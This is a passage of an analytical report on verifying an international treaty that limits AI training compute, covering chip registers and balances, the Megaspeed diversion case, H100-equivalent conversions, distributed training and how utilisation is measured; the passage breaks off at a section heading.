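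The treaty has to state its smallest violation as an amount of compute within a given time, because a violator with more time needs fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites and other methods can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. A hidden site would need about that many chips to complete 10^25 FLOP in a month, but only 790 if it could run undisturbed for a year. If inspectors could be confident of discovering any undeclared site within 90 days, the violator would need at least 3,200.

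Utilisation of 40 per cent is only a working assumption, and measuring the real figure is a separate problem. For planning, the verifier should assume that the violator is competent. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and half the peak rate. On those assumptions, an H100 does about two and a half times as much computation, and the number of chips needed falls from 9,600 to 3,900. Newer chips would lower the count further, so it is safer to express the result in H100-equivalents.

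A violator may not need to hide a whole run. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could declare a run of 9 × 10^24, copy the resulting model to a secret site and add a little over 10^24 FLOP there. About 1,000 chips could do that in a month. The limit on further training in the draft by Scher and colleagues would cover this only for models made before the treaty took effect. Unless drafters extend it to later models, the smallest violation to be caught should be well below 10^25 FLOP.

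### Why the tolerance is an amount and not a percentage

If inspectors accounted for the invented country's compute to within 1 per cent, which would be excellent for most national statistics, they could still miss 50,000 of its five million chips. That is enough for five simultaneous runs of 10^25 FLOP, each lasting 30 days. Inspectors could also miss runs by mismeasuring use. If they overestimated the average utilisation of declared work by one percentage point, the difference over a month would be enough compute for about thirteen such runs.

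What the treaty can tolerate is an absolute amount of compute, set by the smallest violation. The corresponding percentage depends on the size of the country:

tolerable share = chips needed for the smallest violation ÷ chips in the country

For a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP, the tolerable share is 9.6 per cent in a country with 100,000 chips, about 1 per cent in one with a million and 0.2 per cent in one with five million. These are upper limits, because the share has to cover all sources of error combined. They would also tighten over time. If the invented country doubled its stock in a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to a third, the tolerable share would fall to a sixth of its earlier value, or about 0.03 per cent.

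Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their share of the world's total. A secret project with 10,000 chips can do as much in a world with 200 million chips as in a world with 20 million. They are responding to people who think it is pointless to track down existing chips because new production will soon far outnumber them.

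All four proposals with thresholds aim to prevent dangerous models, and a single undeclared run could defeat that aim. A percentage would make sense if the treaty were instead meant to keep rivals in balance. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of the great powers' warships, and one extra ship in a large fleet would not have upset the balance. Similarly, if two rivals capped their chips only to keep either from pulling far ahead, both might accept an error of 1 per cent.

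Drafters also have to decide whether the tolerance applies to each facility or to the whole country. One run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, and a facility with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors passed every facility where they could account for 91 per cent of the chip-hours, no single facility would have enough unexplained chip-hours for a run, but fifty such facilities together would have enough for about 47 runs. To keep the country's total below one run, inspectors could leave only about 0.2 per cent of each facility's chip-hours unexplained, which is about what 190 chips provide in a month.

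## Counting the chips: the register and the chip balance

To say whether 190 chips are unaccounted for in a facility of 100,000, inspectors have to know which chips should be there. They need a register that lists each chip known to the verifier, with its identity, type, owner and declared site. They also need a chip balance, in which the verifier starts with the previous count, adds the chips that came in, subtracts those that went out and compares the result with the chips on site.

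### Building the register

The count naturally starts at the factory, where a chipmaker's production records show how many chips of each type it has finished. The chipmaker can also give every chip a serial number and the secret key that a location check relies on. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the verifier follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. If a country imports its chips, the chipmaker's records also come from someone other than the country under inspection. If those records show 5.2 million chips sold into the invented country and its facilities declare five million, the verifier knows to ask about the other 200,000.

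Sales records connect each chip to a buyer, but the first buyer is often not the company that will run it. A server manufacturer may put eight chips into a machine and sell it to a distributor, who sells it to a cloud company, so the verifier needs records from all three. The US remote-access rule will generate some of these records. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries. It exempts transactions with qualifying companies that have US headquarters, but those transactions must also be reported. The US government will learn about many new arrivals, but not about chips that were already there. A treaty verifier would benefit only if the US government shared this information.

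The operators then declare what they hold at each site, and inspectors count it when the treaty enters into force. This count is the opening stock for every later balance. A facility with 100,000 H100s, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. At one server a minute, reading all the serial numbers would take about 208 hours, or 21 hours each for a team of ten, which is manageable for one building. With fifty facilities, inspectors have to stop chips from moving during the count or compare serial numbers across sites afterwards. Otherwise an operator who had hidden 2,000 chips could make up the shortfall with chips that inspectors had already counted at another site.

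### Chips that are hard to enter

Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter the register through declarations when a country joins. They argue that if the tracking of new production works, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only at the start, because no more can reach unmonitored owners. That may be right, but the approach then depends heavily on the first list being complete. A chip missing from that list won't appear in a later production record, because it was made before tracking began.

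Chips sold before the treaty are difficult to register. The maker may still know the serial number and the original customer, but that customer may have resold the chip or gone bankrupt. Singaporean prosecutors allege that two companies bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A register built only from first sales could list all those servers under the wrong company.

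Smuggled chips are even harder to count, because several of the people who handle them have reasons to keep no records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch used two methods. It added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle. The medians were reassuringly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but both ranges are wide. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of diversion is discovered, and Epoch allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

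Epoch's combined range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for about 136 simultaneous month-long runs of 10^25 FLOP at 9,600 H100s each. A treaty that included China would have to give the present owners a reason to declare these chips. Selling them isn't illegal within China, according to Epoch, so owners might have little to fear at home, but a truthful declaration could still expose their suppliers abroad, so an amnesty might help.

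The register also has to include chips from makers outside the supply chain the verifier monitors. Epoch AI takes its production figures for the Chinese company Huawei from outside analysts, and it works from revenue and an annual report for Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. These figures are useful for estimating a total but contain no serial numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory the verifier can't track. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible at present because of its size and complexity, so the immediate obstacle is probably access to known factories.

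### How far public data reach

Outsiders have already tried to work out who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It has identified the facilities for only about 15 per cent of the total, or roughly three million chips. At least 12.7 million chips therefore have a known owner but no publicly identified facility.

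Epoch AI estimated the large companies' shares from evidence such as revenue, capital spending and analysts' figures. For example, it attributes about half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nobody tracked the 15.7 million chips by serial number from factory to rack. A verifier could use the estimate to challenge an implausible national declaration, but not to identify which chips were missing.

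The 15 per cent figure is firmer evidence about particular places, because Epoch confirmed details of the facilities with permits, company documents and satellite images. But it is a poor guide to what a government could find, because Epoch looked only for large, visible sites and used public sources. An inspectorate could demand declarations and send people to check them.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Their figures, 20.2 million for the world and 1.12 million for China, are close to those implied by Epoch's estimates. Epoch describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million, and nearly 300,000 as roughly a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which implies 1.2 million. The match isn't proof, since "roughly 3 per cent" could imply a stock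 of anywhere from 19 to 26 million. But if the units are H100-equivalents, the invented country's five million H100s are about a quarter of the world's capacity and not necessarily a quarter of its chips. Anyone drawing up a balance has to settle which unit each figure uses before subtracting one from another.

### One year at one facility

The balance itself is simple:

unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − retirements − closing count

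Suppose inspectors count 100,000 chips at one of the invented country's facilities on 1 January. Over the year some chips fail. The operator sends some of those back to the manufacturer, scraps others, and receives replacements. On 31 December the inspectors return and count 99,500 chips. All the figures below are invented, including the failure rate.

| Entry | As the records show it | After correcting the dates |
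|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Arrivals | + 4,600 | + 4,100 |
| Departures (returns to the manufacturer) | − 3,000 | − 3,120 |
| Retirements (scrapped chips) | − 1,200 | − 1,450 |
| Expected stock | 100,400 | 99,530 |
| Closing count | 99,500 | 99,500 |
| Unaccounted for | 900 | 30 |

Although no one has cheated, 900 chips are missing on paper, nearly five times the 190 or so that inspectors could leave unexplained. The supplier recorded 500 chips as delivered when they left its warehouse on 29 December, but they arrived on 4 January. Another 120 failed chips left the facility on 30 December, but the manufacturer didn't log the return until the new year. The operator also had 250 broken chips shredded in December, but the recycling company dated the certificates in January. Once the inspectors put these 870 chips in the right year, 30 are still missing. The cause might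 be counting mistakes, illegible labels or theft.

Leaving out spares can create a much larger gap. Of the 99,500 chips, 1,800 were in boxes in a storeroom. If the inspectors had counted only the chips in the racks, 2,700 chips in the records would have been unaccounted for.

Gaps caused by timing tend to reverse. The next year starts from the count of 99,500, and in its first week the building gains 500 chips that the supplier has already recorded. The late paperwork then subtracts 370 returned or scrapped chips that had left before the count. If nothing else went wrong, the second year would show a surplus of 870, and the two years together would leave the same 30 unexplained. If somebody had diverted 870 chips, the surplus would not appear. Inspectors should therefore keep a running total of the gaps as well as judging each year alone. However, a violator could finish a month-long training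 run long before the second count.

A balance can also come to zero when chips are missing. For example, an operator could remove 1,000 working chips and account for them with false scrap certificates. This is a good reason for inspectors to certify the scrapping themselves, as they would under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If an operator secretly swaps 500 registered chips for 500 unregistered ones, the total doesn't change, but comparing serial numbers would reveal the swap.

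### Megaspeed's balance

The best-known attempt to draw up such a balance from the outside concerns Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose chips Nvidia's chief executive said his staff had counted one by one. Epoch quotes the news agency Bloomberg as reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. According to the same reporting, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Taking the opening stock as zero, and assuming that no chips left or broke, the balance is:

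0 + 136,000 − 0 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

So 37 per cent of the imports are unexplained. Nvidia may well have counted every chip it was shown, but a count gives only the last figure in the balance. It can't show whether other chips had arrived and left before the count.

Each figure has weaknesses. The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records gathered by a company called Big Trade Data, according to an account carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. If Megaspeed moved chips from one of those countries to the other, both sets of records might include them. The figure of 86,000 is a conversion from servers and racks, and it may leave out chips in a warehouse. If Nvidia finished cataloguing before November, chips that arrived between then and November would also look missing, and one large delivery in that period could account for a good deal of the gap. Scrap could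 hardly account for much of it, because more than half of the imported hardware belonged to Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation and few of those chips should have worn out.

Epoch includes the 50,000 chips in its tally of publicly alleged diversions. It assumes that most were powerful Blackwell chips, so it counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of the tally's total. Epoch also says that the allegations are largely unproven in court, and its model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

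In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed an investigation into Megaspeed, which Commerce had opened in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed, gives no number of missing chips and doesn't describe what the agents found.

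CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* reports Megaspeed's claim that reviews by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers. Malaysia has been examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported any hardware. By mid-November, Malaysia had not established that it had, according to Tom's Hardware, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the equipment had left the country.

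On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. They now need permission to obtain US exports, and the department is likely to refuse it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that diversion happened, as the news site Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, so the listing is not a finding that the 50,000 chips went to China.

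Other research hasn't closed the balance either. The non-profit group C4ADS (2026) reported in September that Megaspeed has opaque owners who may have ties to China, which is relevant to motive. The report's figure of $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports comes from Bloomberg and the New York Times, so it doesn't independently confirm the number of chips.

Megaspeed may produce better evidence itself. On 12 November it said it had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, the number of which it had not disclosed. A new count with serial numbers would improve on a figure converted from the number of racks, especially if the lawyers compared it with the sellers' lists. To explain the gap, they would also have to document any chips that Megaspeed had sold, returned, scrapped or moved. Outsiders may reasonably want to see those documents, since Megaspeed is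 paying for the work.

### Why successful location checks are not a count

A verifier can't avoid this accounting by sending every chip a location check and counting the replies. At the end of the invented facility's year, 97,700 chips are in the racks and able to reply. If nobody has removed old entries from the register, it still contains the original 100,000 identities and the 4,600 that the supplier reported, a total of 104,600. Even if every chip in the racks replies, the verifier will get no reply for 6,900 of the registered identities.

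Inspectors have a harmless explanation for all but 30 of those 6,900 chips. Of the rest, 1,800 are spares, 500 are on the lorry, 3,120 were returned to the manufacturer and 1,450 were scrapped. The verifier needs both the records and the physical count to separate the 30 from the others.

The register can also contain the same chip twice. If a manufacturer repairs a chip and gives it a new identity, the verifier has to delete the old identity, or the facility will appear to be missing a chip. An operator who extracted a chip's secret key could do more damage by having another computer answer for a chip that had been moved abroad. The verifier might notice one identity in two places if the original chip also kept replying, but the operator could keep the original offline.

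The replies also don't cover chips that nobody enrolled. If the operator installed 5,000 of them in the next hall, the verifier would still receive 97,700 valid replies. If every identity belongs to a different chip and no one has copied a key, the replies prove that at least 97,700 chips exist. To enforce a cap of 100,000, the verifier needs to know that there are no more than 100,000, and repeating the check on the same identities every hour can't establish that. Inspectors can check this for one building by walking through every hall and storeroom, but for a country they also have to compare the register with production and sales records and look for buildings that nobody declared.

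## From counted chips to computing capacity

Even an exact count of chips isn't a quantity of computation, because a hall of 100,000 new chips can do several times as much as a hall of 100,000 old ones. To get from the count to capacity, the most computation that the chips could perform in a period, inspectors multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's peak rate and by the seconds available, then add up the results:

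capacity = sum over chip types of (number × peak rate × seconds available)

For example, a facility might run 80,000 H100s throughout a 30-day month and install another 20,000 halfway through. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the first group could perform 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the second 2.6 × 10^25, for a monthly total of 2.3 × 10^26. Spare chips in a storeroom count too, unless inspectors have sealed the boxes, because without seals nobody can be sure the chips stayed there between visits.

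The number of chips comes from the previous count, and the number of seconds is easy to agree on. The peak rate is the most open to dispute.

### Which operations to count

A chip has several peak rates because it works faster on numbers with fewer bits. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* notes that developers have been moving to these shorter formats. Nvidia's recent chips can also skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern. Counting the skipped multiplications as work doubles the peak again. Engineers call this higher figure the sparse rate and the ordinary one the dense rate.

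A stock of 100,000 H100s has a monthly capacity of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the dense 16-bit rate, 5.1 × 10^26 at the dense 8-bit rate and 1.0 × 10^27 at the sparse 8-bit rate. An operator that wanted to understate its capacity would quote the first figure. A treaty therefore has to specify the number format in advance and apply the same rule to capacity as to compute used. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives no discount for lower precision, so a verifier applying it would have to calculate capacity at the chip's fastest format.

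Integer operations need a separate rule, because some chips reach their highest 8-bit rate only on integers, and an integer operation isn't strictly a floating-point operation (FLOP).

### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

The most widely used conversion is the one in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. It divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations, integer or floating-point, by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. On this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch chose 8 bits because it understands that developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and that the major laboratories also train with them.

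US export rules instead use total processing performance, which is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by a data-centre contractor, calculates this for Nvidia's H200: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The H100 has the same peak rate and therefore the same score, so the remote-access rule's limit of 12 million units equals about 750 H100s.

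The two measures usually agree. A chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit operations has the same total processing performance whichever rate is used, and Epoch AI says that peak rates usually scale this way. When a manufacturer has published only one rate, total processing performance is easier to use because it needs no assumption about the other. Huawei, for example, has not published an 8-bit rate for its Ascend 910C, so You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, assume that it is about double the 16-bit rate of 780 to 800 trillion operations a second.

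The measures differ when a chip has an unusually fast format or lacks one that competing chips have. The table shows each chip's speed as a multiple of the H100's dense 8-bit rate, first in the chip's fastest format, including integer formats, and then in its fastest floating-point format.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations, integers included | Fastest format with a fractional part |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 (8-bit) |
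| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 to 2.5 | 4.5 (4-bit) |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2.3 (8-bit) |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.7 | 0.7 (8-bit) |
| Huawei 910C | 0.8 | 0.4 (16-bit) |

The B200 and the TPUv7 are nearly level in the first column, but the B200 is almost twice as fast in the second. The 910C is ahead of the Trainium2 in one column and behind it in the other. A site with 100,000 910Cs has a capacity of 80,000 H100-equivalents if integers count and 40,000 if they don't, so it could rank above or below a site with 60,000 H100s. A treaty between the United States and China would have to choose one of these columns, and each side's negotiators would know which one favored their own chips.

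Even the B200's value in the first column is uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, which implies 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and a ratio of 2.3. Epoch's figures for smuggled chips imply 2.5. Nvidia sells the chip in more than one configuration, which may explain the gap. Over a million B200s, the difference is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly twenty month-long runs of 10^25 FLOP. Published rates for Huawei's older 910B vary more widely, from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second depending on the variant. You and colleagues estimate that Huawei made about 600,000 of these chips in 2024 and 2025. Even if that count is exact, the stock could amount to anywhere from 170,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents. The register should therefore record the exact variant of every chip, and the treaty should set an agreed rating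 for each, so that nobody has to argue about data sheets during an inspection.

### Memory and networking

Neither measure accounts for memory. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two chips score the same on both measures. But when a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much output as the H100 on one of Meta's Llama models. That figure is a best case from an investor's article, but there is no doubt that the H200 generates text faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index Epoch introduced in November 2026, which includes memory and communication between chips.

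US regulators have changed which specifications they use to decide which chips to restrict. In 2023 they dropped the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. The January 2026 policy for China added a limit on memory speed to the one on processing performance, so a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that memory speed was included because faster memory lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently.

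If a treaty limits FLOP, the capacity calculation should exclude memory. Faster memory brings a chip closer to its peak without raising the peak, so the verifier will capture its effect when measuring use. A treaty meant to limit how many AI agents a country can run at once would need a measure more like Epoch's index.

### An exact count with the wrong capacity

Epoch's table of alleged diversions lists about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s because many of them are thought to be B200s. The same number of chips would be equivalent to about 49,000 H100s if they were all A100s, the generation before the H100, and about 390,000 if they were all B200s, so the same count could represent an eightfold range of capacity.

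Estimates of total chip smuggling into China have the same problem. Epoch AI compares its central estimate, 466,000 chips by the end of 2025, with one of 378,000 by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Epoch's chip count is 23 per cent higher, but its estimate of computing capacity is 47 per cent higher, largely because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer generation. Chip counts and computing capacity can also diverge in legal sales. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing capacity it shipped doubled.

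An operator could exploit this by putting the labels of broken H100s on smuggled B200s. If one of the invented country's facilities declared 100,000 H100s but 10,000 of its chips were relabeled B200s, inspectors would still count 100,000 chips.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared: 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual: 90,000 H100s and 10,000 B200s | 100,000 | 115,000 |
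| Difference | 0 | 15,000 |

The chip balance shows no discrepancy, yet the facility has 15,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, more than enough for a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP. Each mislabelled B200 hides 1.5 H100-equivalents, so about 127 of them, which would fill sixteen of the facility's 12,500 servers, would use up the roughly 190 H100-equivalents that inspectors can leave unexplained in a facility of this size.

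The opposite error also matters. If 10,000 chips declared as H100s are really A100s, the facility has less capacity than declared. That breaks no cap, but the H100s with those serial numbers may be running elsewhere.

Reading bar codes wouldn't expose either trick. Inspectors could time a standard program on a sample of chips, which would reveal an A100 passed off as an H100 because the older chip can't finish in time. The test wouldn't reliably reveal a B200 passed off as an H100, since an operator can slow a fast chip down. Inspectors therefore have to examine the hardware itself or, if the chip supports it, get cryptographic proof of its model.

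The January 2026 export policy includes a check of this kind. A laboratory in the United States has to test every shipment before it leaves for China and confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory and connections are at or below the figures in the licence application. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory test a representative sample rather than every chip. An exporter who wanted to pass off a powerful chip as a weaker one would have the same reason to slow it down, so the laboratory would also need to check that nobody could later remove the restriction.

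### One cluster or many sites

Ten thousand H100s have a peak rate of 10^19 FLOP/s whether they are in one hall or spread across a thousand office basements. The difference may not matter much for answering users' questions, because a single server can often handle a request. Training is harder to spread out because developers usually give groups of chips different portions of the data, and after every step the groups have to combine their results before any of them can continue.

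Sending one 16-bit number for each of a model's 107 billion weights takes about 29 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the computation in each step takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle during these transfers for more than 99 per cent of the time. Inside a data centre, each chip commonly has a connection 400 times as fast, and thousands of these connections work in parallel.

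Since 2023, researchers have reduced this penalty with a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps, then sends only the total change in the weights. The sites average their changes and start the next round from the result. In the example above, if the sites exchanged changes every 500 steps, they would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait about 1,700, so the chips would be busy about three-quarters of the time. Compressing the changes from 16 bits per weight to 4 would raise that to about 92 per cent.

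*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a model of 107 billion weights over a one-gigabit network, which its authors believed to be the largest model anyone had trained on a decentralised cluster. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a 12-billion-weight model trained across four regions of the United States on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training, and the model performed as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. Sites could use different generations of chip running at different speeds, and a failure at one site didn't stop the others. These features would help someone train a model on whatever chips they could hide.

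These results are some way from a secret frontier run. The number of weights measures a model's size, not how much training it received. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token, or fragment of text, so a 107-billion-weight model would need to process about 16 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) also notes that researchers had matched ordinary training with up to eight copies of the model. It adds that they had mostly compared how well the models predicted text, and had done little testing of how the models performed on tasks after further training. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites findings that the method becomes more effective as models grow, and that in some settings it beats ordinary training.

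How widely the 10,000 chips are scattered therefore matters a good deal. Four sites of 2,500 chips would need four copies of the model, well within the range that researchers have tested. Splitting the chips into 1,250 separate servers of eight would require 1,250 copies, each small enough to fit in one server. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. Just running Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama model at 16 bits takes about 1,053 gigabytes, according to Wing VC, and training takes several times more. An operator could divide one copy among several servers, but those servers would again need fast connections between them.

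A verifier can treat thousands of isolated servers as a less urgent danger than one large cluster, but should still count their full capacity. Any discount would depend on the state of research, and one that was reasonable in 2023 would be too generous now. Under the definition of a cluster in the draft by Scher and colleagues, four sites with links of 5 gigabits per second each would stay below the 25-gigabit threshold. The draft would still cover them if they worked on the same task, but inspectors would first have to discover that they did.

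### Capacity as a ceiling on use

Chips can't perform more computation than their capacity, so if the capacity is below the treaty's limit, the verifier doesn't need to measure use. Koopmanschap and Barten base their comparison of treaty proposals on the same idea, that capacity must be under control wherever somebody has enough of it to break an agreement. An H100 running at its dense 8-bit peak for a year would perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so an owner with fewer than 160 of them couldn't complete a 10^25 FLOP run within a year unless other owners joined in.

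The ceiling is reliable only if the verifier calculates it at the fastest rate that the treaty counts. A treaty might limit a country's total use to 5 × 10^27 FLOP a month. A country with a million H100s has a monthly capacity of 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits, which is below the limit, and 5.1 × 10^27 at 8 bits, which is above it. If the treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, inspectors who relied on the 16-bit figure would wrongly conclude that the country couldn't exceed the limit.

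With 900,000 H100s, the country would be under the limit at either rate, with room for about 75,000 more. Inspectors could then focus on whether the country had hidden about 75,000 chips, without monitoring what the 900,000 were doing. They could also tolerate far more mistakes in the register than if they were trying to rule out a single run of 10^25 FLOP.

The invented country, with five million H100s, has a monthly capacity of 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP at 8 bits, about five times the limit. If inspectors relied on this ceiling, they would have to confirm that just over four million of the chips were switched off all month. If the chips averaged 15 per cent of their peak, however, the country could leave all five million on and still comply, since they would perform about 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP. To prove this, it would have to let somebody measure how much computation the chips performed.

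## From capacity to compute actually used

A verifier who wants to know how much computation a group of chips performed can start from their capacity and find out how much of it the operator used:

compute used = capacity × share of time running × utilisation while running

Multiplying the last two factors gives the overall utilisation. If an operator runs its chips for 80 per cent of the month at half their peak rate, overall utilisation is 40 per cent, the same as if it ran them all month at 40 per cent of peak.

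One facility in the invented country has 100,000 H100s, which could perform 2.6 × 10^26 16-bit FLOP in a 30-day month. The table shows how much of this capacity the operator would use at three levels of utilisation, and how much computation a 10 per cent error in the total used would represent.

| Overall utilisation | Compute used (FLOP) | Capacity left unused (FLOP) | 10 per cent error in compute used (FLOP) |
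|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

Each percentage point of utilisation represents 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so an error of four points is enough to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the operator declared 20 per cent and inspectors knew only that the true figure was between 20 and 60, they couldn't rule out ten undeclared runs of that size.

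### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

Engineers report utilisation in two ways, both as a share of the same capacity. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips execute, including repeats.

In training, hardware FLOP utilisation exceeds model FLOP utilisation mainly because of recomputation. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, in which the software works out how to change each weight. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight for each token and the backward pass about four. A developer who repeats the whole forward pass therefore executes eight operations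 for every six that the model requires. A facility with a model FLOP utilisation of 40 per cent would then have a hardware FLOP utilisation of 53 per cent. Even if nobody has cheated, the difference over a month comes to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, equal to three and a half training runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

Inference has no backward pass, and Baker and colleagues treat the two measures as equal for inference by default. They can still differ, for example in services where a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, because the chips also do work on the drafts that the larger model rejects.

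Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. It involves both inference, when the model generates many attempts, and training, when the developer uses the scored attempts to update the weights. Chips may also sit idle while the longest attempts finish. The ratio between hardware and model FLOP therefore varies between runs, depending on how the developer divides time between generating attempts and updating weights, and on whether discarded attempts count.

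A treaty has to define which operations count toward a training run's compute. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act (2025) let developers leave out recomputation done to save memory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts all operations actually performed. A run of 10^25 FLOP under the European rule could therefore count as up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP under the draft.

Baker and colleagues (2025) reported that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and that developers commonly reach about 50 per cent in training. Their figures come from studies published between 2022 and 2024. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in a worked example. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran large matrix multiplications on an Nvidia A100 and measured 79 per cent of the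 chip's published peak with 16-bit numbers and 49 per cent with 8-bit ones. A working facility would probably do worse, because almost nothing slowed the chip down in this laboratory test.

### What each method records

A verifier can estimate a facility's compute use in several ways, but none measures FLOP directly. The last column of the table lists errors that could affect every chip in the same way.

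| Method | What it records | How a verifier gets to FLOP | Possible shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | Instructions run, or how long the arithmetic units were busy | Multiply by the operations per instruction, or by the peak rate | Altered or faulty software reports the readings |
| Signed logs | Occasional snapshots of the model in memory | Match each snapshot to a training record and count the operations | A flaw in the logging software |
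| Electricity metering | Energy used | Subtract overhead and divide by the energy per operation | A wrong figure for the energy per operation |
| Network monitoring | Data moving between chips, or in and out of the building | Identify the job and count its operations | A flaw in the monitoring device or in how it identifies jobs |
| Operator declarations | Models, data and chip-hours | Apply a formula to the declared figures | The same wrong assumption in every declaration |
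| Re-running declared work | Whether a sample gives the declared results | Count the operations in the sample and scale up | A difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's |

### Counters and signed logs

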